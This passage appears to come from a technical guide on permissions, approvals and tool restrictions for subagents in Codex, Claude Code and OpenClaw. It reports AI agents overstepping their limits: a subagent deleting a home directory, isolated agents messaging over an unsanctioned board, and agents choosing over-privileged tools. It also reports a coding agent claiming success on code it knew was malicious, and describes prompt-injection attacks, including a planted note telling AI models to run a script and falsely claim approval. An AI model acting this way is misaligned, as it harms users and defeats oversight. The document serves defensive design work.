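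Subagents of the same parent also share its rules, so under the same conditions an approval for one should apply to the others. Codex also saves the rule to a file in its home folder, where it can outlast the session. The change's author describes sharing as "closer to the end state" they want, but expects to revisit the design when Codex's permissions change.

Sharing approval rules between agents saves the user from answering the same question for every subagent, but it is risky when the rules are broad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`. Such a rule lets Codex run any Python script outside the sandbox. If a user saves it for a subagent that needs one harmless script, the root agent and the other subagents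 may get the same permission.

A sensible habit is to approve subagents' requests one call at a time and save a lasting rule only for a command that every agent may run. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, "time drift", which includes cases where the effects of a one-off task outlast it. If a user gives a lasting approval just to finish one task, it can similarly remain in effect afterwards, even if no agent misbehaves.

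Codex excludes one agent, a reviewer called the guardian, from this sharing. The guardian starts with Codex's built-in safety checks and none of the parent's command rules. According to a comment in the code, those rules could influence the reviewer or silently approve commands. If the guardian inherited them, an approval that the user gave to a worker could weaken the check on that worker.

### Plans that nobody has to read

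In Claude Code's agent teams, one kind of approval involves no decision by a person or a model. If the lead is in plan mode when it starts a teammate, the teammate also begins in plan mode and can't edit the project. When its plan is ready, the teammate sends the lead an approval request. Claude Code approves the request in the lead's session as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing the plan. The teammate then leaves plan mode and starts work.

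This doesn't break the rule against approval by message, because the harness grants the approval under a fixed policy. The teammate's edits and commands also remain subject to the usual permission checks. But a user who expects plan mode to give them a chance to object could be surprised. When a user's own session is in plan mode, Claude Code shows them the finished plan and blocks edits until they approve it, except in interactive terminal sessions where `bypassPermissions` is available.

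The difference matters most for plans whose individual steps look harmless. A teammate might plan to replace a login system by editing 12 files. Each edit could seem reasonable on its own, though the user would have rejected the replacement. Permission prompts are a poor way for the user to discover the plan, especially if the session allows file edits without asking.

A user who wants to read the plan before it is carried out can split the job between two teammates. The first gets only tools for reading and searching, so it can't make edits even after Claude Code approves its plan. The lead then starts a second teammate to carry out the plan. The user should tell the lead to wait for a reply before starting the second teammate, since it could otherwise continue on its own.

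### A reviewer in place of the user

Asking a person about every risky action makes long jobs impractical. If a user starts five subagents and leaves for lunch, all five may be waiting for answers when the user returns. Frequent prompts can also make the answers worse. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users turn off the sandbox to avoid interruptions, and others approve commands they don't fully understand.

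Anthropic says that Claude Code users accept 93% of manual prompts. Users may be approving requests carelessly, but careful reviewers would also approve most requests if most were harmless.

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex still runs most actions inside the sandbox without asking. When the main agent requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent decides whether to allow it, considering the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely harm. This reviewer can approve a risky action if the user explicitly requested it. At the time of the announcement, it used GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort.

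Separating the reviewer from the main agent matters because the main agent is trying to finish the task and may treat an approval request as an obstacle, while the reviewer's only job is to judge the action. The user also gave the reviewer its authority by choosing it in the settings, whereas a subagent that sends an approval message on the user's behalf has only its own claim to that authority.

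OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from an internal deployment. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of 3, or 240 times as often. OpenAI gives the general figure as roughly 200.

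A denial comes with a reason, which the main agent can use to choose a safer approach. The agent could also keep rewording its request until the reviewer approves it, so Codex stops the run after several denials.

OpenAI tested how often the reviewer approved normal work and how often it caught dangerous actions:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Internal requests to leave the sandbox, compared with users' approvals | 99.1% approved |
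| Synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, such as irreversible operations | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections aimed at running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% denied |
| MonitoringBench [Hard] | 96.1% caught through at least one action |

The first result measures agreement with users, some of whom approve requests without understanding them, so it is better evidence of convenience than of safety. The second is more worrying because, at that rate, the reviewer would let through about 97 of every 1,000 overeager actions it should deny. The result for prompt injections falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues judge that many of the missed cases weren't serious.

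Auto-review is not presented as a security guarantee, and human and automated attackers misled it into approving commands. It also can't see actions that stay inside the sandbox, and a model that hides its purpose may write a request that looks harmless. Auto-review is therefore better suited to replacing a tired user's approval than to replacing the sandbox.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction with the classifier in `auto` mode. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began using this mode by default on 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic warns that it "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. Even in `auto` mode, a user can require a prompt for particular actions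 by writing an ask rule.

Both reviewers compare an action with what the user wanted, which is harder to establish for a subagent because its instructions come from another agent. If the root agent leaves out the user's warning not to publish anything, the subagent's task may seem to permit publication. A reviewer that relied on the task alone would have no record of the warning. Trębacz and colleagues don't discuss how Auto-review establishes the user's intent in a subagent's thread.

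### When delegation drops a restriction

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which a user asked a Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project folder. A subagent instead ran a delete command that destroyed most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised.

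To study how this happens without an attacker, Xu and colleagues built 600 office tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each task includes work the agents must complete and actions the user has reserved. In one, the agents must check supplier payments and prepare a batch, but may not issue any payment until the user approves. The payment tool is available throughout, so only the user's restriction stops an agent from issuing the payments.

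The researchers gave the tasks to single agents, to networks of peers and to hierarchies in which supervisors delegate to workers. The figures below are averages across five models with no added defence.

| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks with all required work completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Peer networks of 2, 4 or 8 agents | 0.6–0.8% | 85.7–87.0% |
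| Hierarchy with one level of supervisors | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Hierarchy with two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Hierarchy with three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Hierarchies completed more work but took unauthorised actions far more often. With three levels instead of two, they completed only half a percentage point more of their tasks, while the rate of unauthorised actions rose by 8.1 points. The number of agents doesn't explain the unauthorised actions, because networks of eight peers had as many workers as the deepest hierarchy and rarely took any. But deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

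More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent rewrote the user's request as a task for another agent. A strong lead model didn't prevent this. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role, the restriction was missing or weaker in 44.7% of multi-agent runs, but the workers seldom did what it prohibited. In hierarchies, all-Sol teams took unauthorised actions in 1.0% of tasks. The rate was 24.9% when Sol led workers running the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. All-Nano teams averaged 9.4%.

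That comparison matters for coding assistants, which commonly save money by having an expensive model plan and cheaper ones do the work. A user who tests the expensive model alone may conclude that it respects restrictions, even though its workers may never receive them. The all-Sol figures deserve some caution because they are all multiples of half a percentage point, which is what 200 tasks would produce, but Xu and colleagues report using 600 in every condition.

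### Checking actions against the original request

Xu and colleagues tested two defences. In both, a separate agent reads the user's original request and the list of tools, then writes a rule for each tool. The rule sets a scope, meaning what the tool may be used for, and a stage, meaning whether the request already authorises its use. When an agent calls the tool, the system scores the call on both and applies the higher score:

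*verdict* = max(*scope*, *stage*)

| Score | Scope | Stage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The call is within scope | The request is sufficient | Allow |
| 1 | Uncertain | The user must approve first | Ask the user |
| 2 | The call is out of scope | Never allowed for this request | Deny |

Preparing the right batch of payments scores 0 for both, so it can go ahead. Issuing those payments is within scope but needs approval, so it scores 0 and 1, and the system asks the user. Preparing payments for an unrelated company scores 2 for scope, so the system denies the call.

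The two defences differ in where they keep the rules. Source stores them outside the group of agents and checks every call against the original version. Chain passes the rules from agent to agent with each task, and each agent may narrow them but can't widen them.

| Measure | Source | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Fewer with every model configuration | None |
| Required calls blocked | At most 3.5% | Up to 54.5% |
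| Effect on completed tasks | At most 4.5 percentage points | Up to 36.3 points lost |
| Extra tokens | 6.6–19.3% | 16.2–42.0% |

Chain stopped every unauthorised action, but it often stopped the required work as well. The delegating agents couldn't foresee which tools their workers would need and removed too many permissions. Source avoided this because agents couldn't alter its rules, even by leaving something out of a message.

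These results support keeping a record of the user's restrictions outside the agents' conversation, but they don't show how well this would work in Codex or Claude Code. Xu and colleagues tested no coding agents and included no hostile instructions. In the main runs with defences, their system approved every confirmation request automatically, so the figures leave out the time a user would spend answering and the mistakes a tired user might make.

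Users of coding assistants can apply part of the idea with existing permission rules. When the root agent writes a task for a subagent, it may leave out an instruction such as "don't push without asking me". In Claude Code, an ask rule for `git push` stays in the settings, so the harness will still prompt the user for approval even if no agent passes the instruction on.

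## Keeping root-only controls away from subagents

A harness can let a subagent edit files and run commands without also letting it question the user, end the session or schedule work for later. Those controls affect the user directly or every agent in the session. Claude Code and OpenClaw, a general framework for running agents, reserve different subsets of them for the root agent.

### What Claude Code reserves

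Anthropic's November 2026 documentation lists eight tools that Claude Code withholds from subagents, even when a subagent's definition includes them. Anthropic explains few of these choices, so the last column gives the most likely reasons, based on how Anthropic's *Tools reference* and guide to subagents describe the tools.

| Tool | What it does | Likely reason for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
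| `AskUserQuestion` | Puts a multiple-choice question to the user | The root agent deals with the user and may already know the answer |
| `EndConversation` | Ends the session and locks it | It would stop every agent's work |
| `EnterPlanMode` | Switches to planning before any coding | The user or the root agent decides how the session proceeds |
| `ExitPlanMode` | Presents a plan for approval and leaves plan mode | The plan for the whole task belongs to the root agent |
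| `ScheduleWakeup` | Sets or cancels the next run of a repeating task | The repeating task belongs to the main conversation |
| `Workflow` | Runs a workflow, which can have its own agents | Workflow agents aren't subject to the usual subagent limits |
| `WaitForMcpServers` | Waits for outside tool servers that are still connecting | The session manages these connections |
| `Agent` | Starts a subagent | Withheld only at the depth limit |

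A subagent without `AskUserQuestion` has to make a choice itself or put the question in its report. This spares the user from answering several agents at once, but a subagent may spend half an hour on the wrong interpretation of its task. The subagent can still trigger a permission prompt, where the user approves or rejects one tool call. Users can set unanswered questions to close after 60 seconds, 5 minutes or 10 minutes, after which Claude continues on its own judgement, but permission prompts never close this way.

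Claude may end a conversation only after sustained abuse and a clear warning, or when the user asks for a demonstration and confirms the request. An ordinary subagent doesn't see the user's conversation, so it couldn't judge whether either condition applied. Resuming the session later also restores the lock, so the user couldn't undo a mistake that way.

As an exception, a subagent whose definition sets `permissionMode: plan` keeps `ExitPlanMode`, since it would otherwise have no way to present its plan.

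Claude Code reserves only some scheduling tools for the root agent. `ScheduleWakeup` is on the list of reserved tools, but `CronCreate`, which schedules a one-off or recurring prompt in the current session, isn't. A separate filter removes `CronCreate` from background subagents, but teammates in an agent team keep it. A foreground subagent without its own tool list apparently inherits it. A subagent's scheduled prompt could then run after the subagent has finished, and Claude Code restores unexpired prompts when the user resumes the session. To let only the root agent schedule work, a user can add `CronCreate` to each subagent's `disallowedTools`.

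Withholding these tools matters more because most of them never trigger a permission prompt, so the user normally has no chance to refuse a particular use. Of the seven tools in the table other than `Workflow`, only `ExitPlanMode` requires permission. Starting a subagent doesn't, and neither do `CronCreate`, `SendMessage` and `TaskStop`.

### Managing the team and giving the final answer

Claude Code also lets only the lead manage an agent team, and the lead's role can't be transferred to a teammate. With two leads, one could shut down a teammate just as the other gave it work. Because the lead never changes, the user also always knows which session receives permission prompts.

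The final answer usually belongs to the root agent too, which can compare the subagents' reports and resolve contradictions before it answers the user.

In the Responses API, the developer's application has to enforce this rule. Each output item includes the name of the agent that produced it, and OpenAI's sample code shows the user only text from `/root`. One sample also requires the text to be marked as a final answer, while others send subagents' text to a log. Without this check, the application could show the user a subagent's unverified claim ("no security problems found") as if it were the result of the whole review.

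### OpenClaw's denials at every depth

OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* denies some tools to every subagent and others only to subagents at the depth limit.

| Which subagents | Tools removed |
|---|---|
| All | `gateway`, `agents_list`, `session_status`, `progress_card`, `cron`, `message`, `sessions_send` and the `conversations_*` tools |
| Those at the depth limit | Also `subagents`, `sessions_list`, `sessions_history` and `sessions_spawn` |

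OpenClaw withholds the tools in the first row from subagents because each one controls the system, interacts with people, delivers messages directly, updates a progress display that belongs to the parent, or does work that the main agent should coordinate. Unlike Claude Code, OpenClaw therefore denies direct messaging and `cron` scheduling to subagents at every depth.

By default, subagents at depths less than 5 keep the four tools in the second row, which they need to manage their own children. A subagent at depth 5 has no children to manage, so it doesn't get these tools. Without them, its communication stays on the route for reporting results, which OpenClaw calls the announce chain.

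OpenClaw recomputes the first layer on every turn, using a stored record that marks the session as a subagent's. This prevents a subagent from gaining `message` or `cron` when someone resumes it or opens it as a visible session in the dashboard. For hidden subagents, OpenClaw also disables `message` before it builds the tool list, so a fault in just one check wouldn't restore the tool.

Users can't restore these tools with an ordinary `allow` or `alsoAllow` entry. They can restrict subagents further with a separate allowlist, which is applied last and can only remove tools. For example, OpenClaw's `coding` profile includes web search but not a browser. Adding `browser` to the subagent allowlist has no effect, because the profile has already left it out. The user has to add it at the profile stage.

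### Five places to enforce a rule

A harness can enforce a rule at five places, from the text the model reads to the operating system.

| Place | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Calls by a model that follows the instruction | Some space in each agent's context | The model disregards it or never receives it |
| Tool list | Every call to the missing tool | The agent can't use the tool for legitimate work either | Another tool has the same effect, or the harness adds the tool back |
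| Refusal when the call arrives | Calls that match a rule or exceed a limit | A wasted call, and rules or scripts to maintain | The rule misses a case, or the script doesn't run |
| Check on caller and target | Calls from the wrong agent or to the wrong agent | A reliable record of each agent's identity and role | A permitted agent makes a harmful call |
| Sandbox | Forbidden effects of shell commands | Some legitimate commands fail | The action happens outside the sandbox, or the user widens it |

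A prompt instruction is the easiest control to write, but in Claude Code it may not reach the agent it is meant for. If a user writes "only the main agent may change the database" in `CLAUDE.md`, the built-in Explore and Plan subagents don't load that file, and a custom subagent can be set to skip it. Ordinary subagents also don't see what the user typed earlier in the conversation. Anthropic advises users to have Claude restate any rule that a subagent needs. For non-interactive runs, version 2.1.205 added a flag, `--append-subagent-system-prompt`, that puts the same text in the prompt of every subagent except forks.

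In the Responses API, OpenAI uses fixed prompt text to tell every subagent that it can start others, so a developer who adds "don't start subagents" gives the model conflicting instructions.

Leaving a tool out of the list is firmer, since the model then can't call it. But a teammate running inside the lead's terminal keeps `SendMessage` even if its denylist includes it and, according to Anthropic, also keeps four task-management tools if the session has them. Claude Code applies the rest of the denylist. The exception presumably exists because teammates coordinate through messages and tasks, but as a result the same definition gives an agent different permissions as a subagent and as a teammate.

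When Claude Code brings back a teammate whose definition came from a project folder the user hasn't trusted, it goes further and leaves out all of the definition's tools and instructions. The teammate gets only the tools that Claude Code adds to every such teammate, so it can message the team but can't read files.

Removing a tool also may not keep information from a subagent if another tool provides it. A background subagent loses `ListAgents` but keeps `TaskStop`. If `TaskStop` receives an ID that doesn't match anything, its error message lists the running background agents with their IDs and descriptions. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the message includes this list when a subagent calls the tool.

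A harness can instead leave the tool visible and refuse the call, as Claude Code does with `Agent` for forks at the depth limit. This prevents nesting as effectively as removing the tool, but wastes a call if the model tries to use it. Because the tool stays visible, the fork keeps the saving from sharing its parent's tool definitions.

Calls can also be refused because of what they contain, usually by a deny rule or a hook, but some faults in a hook let the call through. A Claude Code hook blocks a call by exiting with code 2. If the user forgets to make the script executable on macOS or Linux, the hook fails and blocks nothing. Hooks defined in a project's agent file also don't run until the user has trusted the folder containing that file, even though the subagent does. Trusting a parent folder isn't enough, and a non-interactive session doesn't count as trusted. A restriction that worked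 on a developer's computer could therefore be missing from an automated run. Before relying on a hook, the user can test it by having the subagent attempt a harmless call that the hook should block, in the same environment where the real job will run.

A system can give several agents the same tool list and still restrict who can use a tool by checking which agent calls it. Some of Claude Code's background tasks use the main conversation's list, which includes `EndConversation`. According to Anthropic, the tool is visible to these tasks, but their calls to it don't end the conversation. A system can also check which agent a call targets. In the Responses API, every agent can call `followup_task`, but none can use it on the root agent.

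These checks depend on the harness correctly identifying which agent made a call. They don't stop a confused deputy, which is an agent misled into misusing a call it is allowed to make.

The sandbox limits what a shell command can do to files and the network, however the command is written. It doesn't stop an agent from starting or messaging another agent, because the harness carries out those calls itself. A session therefore needs both a sandbox for the shell and tool lists or caller checks for the control tools.

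### Why a missing tool isn't a boundary

Leaving a tool out of a subagent's list may not prevent the subagent from doing what the tool does if it has a shell, or storage it shares with other agents. It might still pass information to an agent it can't message, for instance, or change a file without an editing tool. This can happen without hostile intent, because a model will often look for another way to finish its task when one method is unavailable.

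Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an August 2026 report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

If a restriction has to hold, the sandbox must also block the other routes. According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, by default Codex commands on a user's own computer have no network access and can write only in the workspace. If the user allows network access, Codex can limit it to a list of approved sites. In Codex's cloud service, the setup phase can use the network and stored secrets. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, so a misled agent can't leak them, and keeps the agent offline by default.

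A sandbox around a whole session doesn't separate the agents inside it from each other. If two subagents can write to the same folder, they can exchange information through it, which no messaging rule covers. Agents that must stay independent, such as two reviewers checking the same change, need separate writable folders as well as tool lists without `SendMessage`.

### Patterns for dividing authority

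The simplest pattern is a worker that can't start other agents, either because its tool list omits the spawning tool or because it is at the depth limit. The worker then has to do its whole task itself, which is acceptable for most reviews and test runs. If the task is too large, the worker can report that, and the root agent can divide it.

Explorers need even less access. In Claude Code, `Read`, `Grep` and `Glob` are enough to search a codebase. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code normally leaves out `Grep` and `Glob` and searches through Bash, but it provides them to a subagent whose tool list includes them and omits Bash, so a user can remove the shell without losing search. In Codex, an explorer should have a read-only sandbox and its own selection of MCP servers, because by default it inherits the parent's.

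When several agents work on the same code, letting only one of them edit it prevents them from overwriting each other's work. It also makes the result easier to check, since the user has only one agent to restrict and one source of changes to review. On a large job, that agent can become a bottleneck. Anthropic advises giving each agent in a team its own set of files, which keeps one writer per file. Agents can also work in separate copies of the repository, but then someone has to merge them.

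Subagents that report only to their parent can't set other agents to work. In Claude Code, this restriction requires leaving `SendMessage` out of the subagent's tools and keeping agent teams off, so that Claude can't turn a named subagent into a teammate. The subagent can always report to its parent. Some subagents do this through `SubagentHandback`, which Claude Code provides even if the subagent's definition forbids it.

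In Claude Code, an entry such as `Agent(explorer, fixer, tester)` limits which types of subagent an agent may start, but only when that agent runs as the main thread of a session. Writing `Agent(verifier)` in a `reviewer` subagent's file therefore doesn't restrict the reviewer to starting `verifier` subagents. To enforce that limit, the user can attach a hook to the reviewer that checks each `Agent` call and blocks every type except `verifier`. A deny rule for `Agent(fixer)` in the session's settings is simpler, but it would also stop the root agent from using the fixer.

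Permissions can also be made to shrink at each layer of the tree. If *E*(*x*) is the set of things agent *x* may do and *Q*(*c*) is the set that a new child's definition asks for, the harness can calculate the child's permissions as:

*E*(*c*) = *E*(parent) ∩ *Q*(*c*)

A subagent never has a permission that its parent lacks, so no agent in the tree can do more than the root agent. For example, suppose the root agent may read files, edit files and run tests, and it starts a reviewer that may only read files and run tests. The reviewer's subagents can't edit files, even if their definitions include that permission.

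OpenClaw's allowlist also only removes tools, but it doesn't guarantee that a subagent has no more permissions than its parent. A subagent starts with the tool policy of its parent or of a different "target" agent, and the restrictions apply after that. If the target agent's policy is broader than the parent's, the subagent could still have tools that the parent lacks. Claude Code has a small exception for permission modes. Teammates inherit most modes from the lead, but not `dontAsk`, so a teammate could ask the user to approve a request that the lead's mode would have refused automatically.

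Under strict shrinking, the root agent has to hold every permission that any subagent needs. OpenCode V2 avoids this by replacing permissions. A harness could also avoid it by recording what an agent may do separately from what it may pass on. If the harness doesn't, the user can let the root agent keep its riskiest permissions but require approval each time it uses them.

Hooks can enforce restrictions that a tool list can't express, such as allowing edits in only one folder. Claude Code also runs session-wide hooks when a subagent starts and when it finishes. The first could record the state of the project's files and the second could check for differences, which would reveal changes made by a subagent that was only supposed to read. This wouldn't prevent the changes, but it could catch them before the root agent's next step.

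OpenAI's example for reviewing a pull request combines several of these patterns. One agent explores the code in a read-only sandbox, another looks for faults, and a third checks documentation through a dedicated MCP server. The configuration also sets the depth limit to 1.

### A permission table for one task

Suppose an online shop sometimes refunds customers one cent too little. The user wants Claude Code to find the cause, fix it and run the tests. The root agent starts one subagent for each task: an explorer, a fixer and a tester.

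| Permission | Root agent | Explorer | Fixer | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read project files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit files | With the user's approval | No | In two folders, with the user's approval | No |
| Run shell commands | `npm test`; others with approval | No | No | `npm test`; others with approval |
| Use the network | No | No | No | No |
| Start agents | These three types | No | No | No |
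| Message agents | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ask the user questions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Give the final answer | Yes | No | No | No |

The root agent normally leaves editing to the fixer subagent, but it keeps permission to edit and run commands because Anthropic describes subagents as inheriting tools from the main conversation. If the root agent's tool list lacked `Edit`, the fixer might not receive it either. Claude Code names the background subagent that is asking for permission, so the user can be suspicious of any edit request that doesn't come from the fixer.

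The user starts the session with the root agent's definition as its main thread, which makes the list of three types binding. The settings below implement most of the table.

| Role | `tools` field | Further restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Root agent | Read, Edit, Write, Bash, `SendMessage`, `AskUserQuestion`, `Agent(explorer, fixer, tester)` | Default permission mode |
| Explorer | Read, Grep, Glob | None |
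| Fixer | Read, Grep, Glob, Edit, Write | A hook that blocks edits outside `src/refunds/` and `tests/refunds/` |
| Tester | Read, Bash | A sandbox that makes the project read-only |

Some restrictions apply to the whole session. An allow rule lets `npm test` run without a prompt, and deny rules block `git push` and reading files that contain passwords. The sandbox blocks shell commands from accessing the network. The user also turns off agent teams so that no subagent gains `SendMessage` as a teammate. Fork mode is off too, so Claude can't give the explorer's task to a copy of the root agent.

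The tester's sandbox is the hardest part to set up because many test programs need to write temporary files. A container could make the project read-only and provide a separate folder for those files. The sandbox also limits the fixer, which has no shell but writes code that the tester runs. Any code with an unwanted side effect would run inside the sandbox.

The sandbox modes in Codex's May 2026 documentation can't enforce the whole table. A read-only mode suits the explorer, but the fixer's `workspace-write` mode allows edits anywhere in the workspace except a few protected folders. The user would therefore have to check for edits outside the two refund folders.

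### Testing the table with a misled explorer

Suppose the explorer reads a note in an outside library with instructions for AI assistants to run a setup script, change the shop's deployment settings and report that the user has approved both. The explorer believes the instructions are genuine.

| What the explorer tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Run the script | It has no shell |
| Change the deployment settings | It has no editing tool |
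| Start the fixer to make the change | It has no `Agent` tool |
| Tell the tester to run the script | It has no `SendMessage` tool |
| Send project files to a website | It has no web or MCP tools |
| Put the instructions in its report | The report reaches the root agent |

Only the last attempt can have any effect, because the root agent might treat the instructions as a useful finding and act on them. The claim of approval has no authority, and the explorer can't answer a permission prompt.

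If the root agent tries to run the script itself, Claude Code asks the user to approve it, and the user never requested a setup script for a rounding error. If the root agent gives the job to the tester, the user sees a similar prompt naming the tester. If the user approves the script by mistake, the sandbox still keeps it off the network. If the root agent asks the fixer to change the deployment settings, the hook blocks the edit because those files are outside the two refund folders.

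The table gives much less protection against a false finding about the refund code. The explorer might report that the fault is in a check that limits the size of refunds and recommend removing it. The fixer is allowed to edit that file, and the user asked for this kind of work. If no test covers the limit, the tester will report success. The only remaining safeguard in the table is the user's approval of the edit.

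The root agent can make this mistake less likely by requiring a file and line number for every finding and reading those lines before it starts the fixer. For a change to payments, it could also start a second explorer with the original bug report and none of the first explorer's conclusions. The same hostile note could still mislead both explorers, so the user should read the final change before releasing it.

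## Broad and narrow tool grants compared

In the refund example, the root agent and its three subagents each had different permissions, but the user could have given all four the same ones. A broad grant gives every agent the same wide set of tools and permissions, while a narrow grant gives each agent only what its task needs.

Let *G* be the set of actions an agent may take and *N* the set its task turns out to need. A grant can then be wrong in two ways:

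- *G* − *N*: the agent has permissions it doesn't need, which an attacker or a mistake can put to use.
- *N* − *G*: the agent lacks permissions it needs, so it may not finish the task.

Broad grants reduce the risk of a missing permission but include many unnecessary ones. Narrow grants include fewer unnecessary permissions but are more likely to omit a needed one, and whoever writes them has to guess *N* before the work starts.

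### The case for broad grants

OpenAI's Responses API is the clearest example of a broad grant, because all agents share one tool list. The root agent can therefore divide a job by subject and give any part to any agent without checking which one has the right tools.

A broad grant also saves handoffs. The agent that finds the refund fault can correct it and run the tests while it still has the code in its context. With narrow roles, that agent has to describe the fault in a report, the fixer has to read the same files again, and a failed test result has to go back through the root agent. Each step uses tokens and can lose a detail. Xu and colleagues found that their hierarchies could also lose the user's restrictions.

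With broad grants, fewer runs fail because of a missing tool. A tester may discover that it has to install a missing package, or an explorer may discover that it needs a shell to find the cause of a fault in the Git history. If the grant is narrow and nobody foresaw the need, the subagent has to stop or find a workaround.

Narrow roles also take work to maintain. Someone has to write a definition and a prompt for each role, then update them when the project gets a new test command or MCP server. The role descriptions take up context too, because Claude reads them to decide when to delegate. Claude Code shows a warning when the descriptions of a user's own subagents exceed 15,000 tokens in total.

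### Reusing the parent's prompt cache

Sharing a tool list can also save money through prompt caching. A model service can store the result of processing a prompt and reuse it for a later prompt, up to the point where the two texts first differ. Tool definitions come before the conversation, so a subagent with a different tool list can't reuse its parent's cached conversation, even if it starts with a copy of every message.

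This is why a fork in Claude Code costs less than a fresh subagent for tasks that need the same context, according to Anthropic. Resumed subagents benefit too, because they can keep using the cache from their first run.

For tasks that need only part of the context, a fork can cost more. Suppose the parent's conversation has *P* tokens, a fresh subagent needs only *S* tokens of background, and a cached token costs a fraction *r* of the normal price. If each agent makes *k* calls to the model, the cost of the background, measured in full-price tokens, is:

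- fork: *k* × *r* × *P*
- fresh subagent: *S* + (*k* − 1) × *r* × *S*

The table assumes a parent conversation of 100,000 tokens and a cached price one tenth of the uncached price. It leaves out any charge for storing the cache or for the new text both agents would produce.

| Background the fresh subagent needs | Calls | Cost of a fork | Cost of a fresh subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
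| 100,000 tokens | 10 | 100,000 | 190,000 |
| 20,000 tokens | 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 20,000 tokens | 10 | 100,000 | 38,000 |

If the task needs the whole conversation, the fork is cheaper in both cases. If it needs only a fifth of the conversation, the fresh subagent is cheaper from the third call on, because the fork includes the entire conversation in every call. A fresh subagent can also run on a cheaper model, while a fork uses its parent's model.

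A harness can keep the saving without giving every agent the same permissions. It can show all agents the same tools and reject some agents' calls, as Claude Code does when a fork at the depth limit calls `Agent`.

### The case for narrow grants

A narrow grant limits the damage a misled agent can do. It also limits the effect of ordinary mistakes, because models often choose a more powerful tool than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six chose such a tool in more than 30% of cases.

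After a temporary failure, models more often choose tools with more privileges than the task requires, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), which cites a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. In a coding assistant, an agent whose database query times out might retry the query with an administrator's tool that can also delete tables.

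Better instructions or training might reduce the habit. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries a prompt that tells agents to retry at the same privilege level before moving to a higher one, and also trains models to use higher privileges only as a last resort. Both remedies depend on the model's choice each time, whereas an agent without the administrator's tool can't make that mistake.

Narrow grants also keep irrelevant text out of an agent's context. If a session has 40 tools with descriptions of 300 tokens each, the list takes up 12,000 tokens. An explorer that needs only three of those tools could work with 900 tokens of descriptions. Anthropic's advice to connect some MCP servers only to the subagents that use them follows the same reasoning.

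Narrow grants also make it possible to give only one agent write access, which avoids conflicting edits and makes changes easier to trace. The other agents can still read in parallel. OpenAI recommends using only one agent for jobs in which several would compete for the same resource or often write to shared data.

### Attacks that pass between agents

Giving agents separate tools doesn't contain an attack if one agent can persuade another to use its tools. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested this kind of attack on three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT). In AutoGen, different agents read files, browsed the web, wrote code and ran it. The user made a harmless request that involved opening a malicious web page or file, and the attack succeeded if the system ran the attacker's code.

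Malicious web pages succeeded in 45–64% of runs, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. Older prompt injections, which planted direct instructions, succeeded in at most 1%. In the new attack, the agent that read the page passed on the attacker's request in an ordinary progress report. The orchestrator trusted the report and gave the job to an agent that could run code.

The paper gives averages of 58–64% for AutoGen on web pages, which may be too low because the results for the four models average 67–77%. The averages for web pages and local files appear to have been swapped.

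A refusal by one agent didn't always protect the system. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote it and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious but reported success, and the orchestrator then had it run the code.

Triedman and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and smaller versions of both, which are old models by late 2026, and they tested no commercial coding assistant. They also didn't test a setup where every agent had every tool, so the results can't show whether a broad grant would have been worse. The results do show that taking the shell away from the agent that reads web pages gives little protection if the orchestrator will run code on its behalf.

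*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a lower success rate of 31% for attacks from one agent on another. It also describes attacks that manipulate the orchestrator into sending sensitive work to an agent that lacks the necessary safeguards. Specialised roles make this possible because the choice of agent then determines which safeguards apply.

### Least-privilege rules for each task

Progent, a system that Shi, He and colleagues (2025) present in *Progent*, limits what agents can do on each task. It works in four steps:

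1. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules for the tools the task needs. A rule can restrict a tool's arguments, for example by allowing Slack messages only to Alice.
2. Progent checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. As the agent learns more about the task, the language model proposes changes to the rules.
4. A separate program works out whether each change would allow more actions. Progent applies a change that only removes permissions, but one that adds permissions needs approval.

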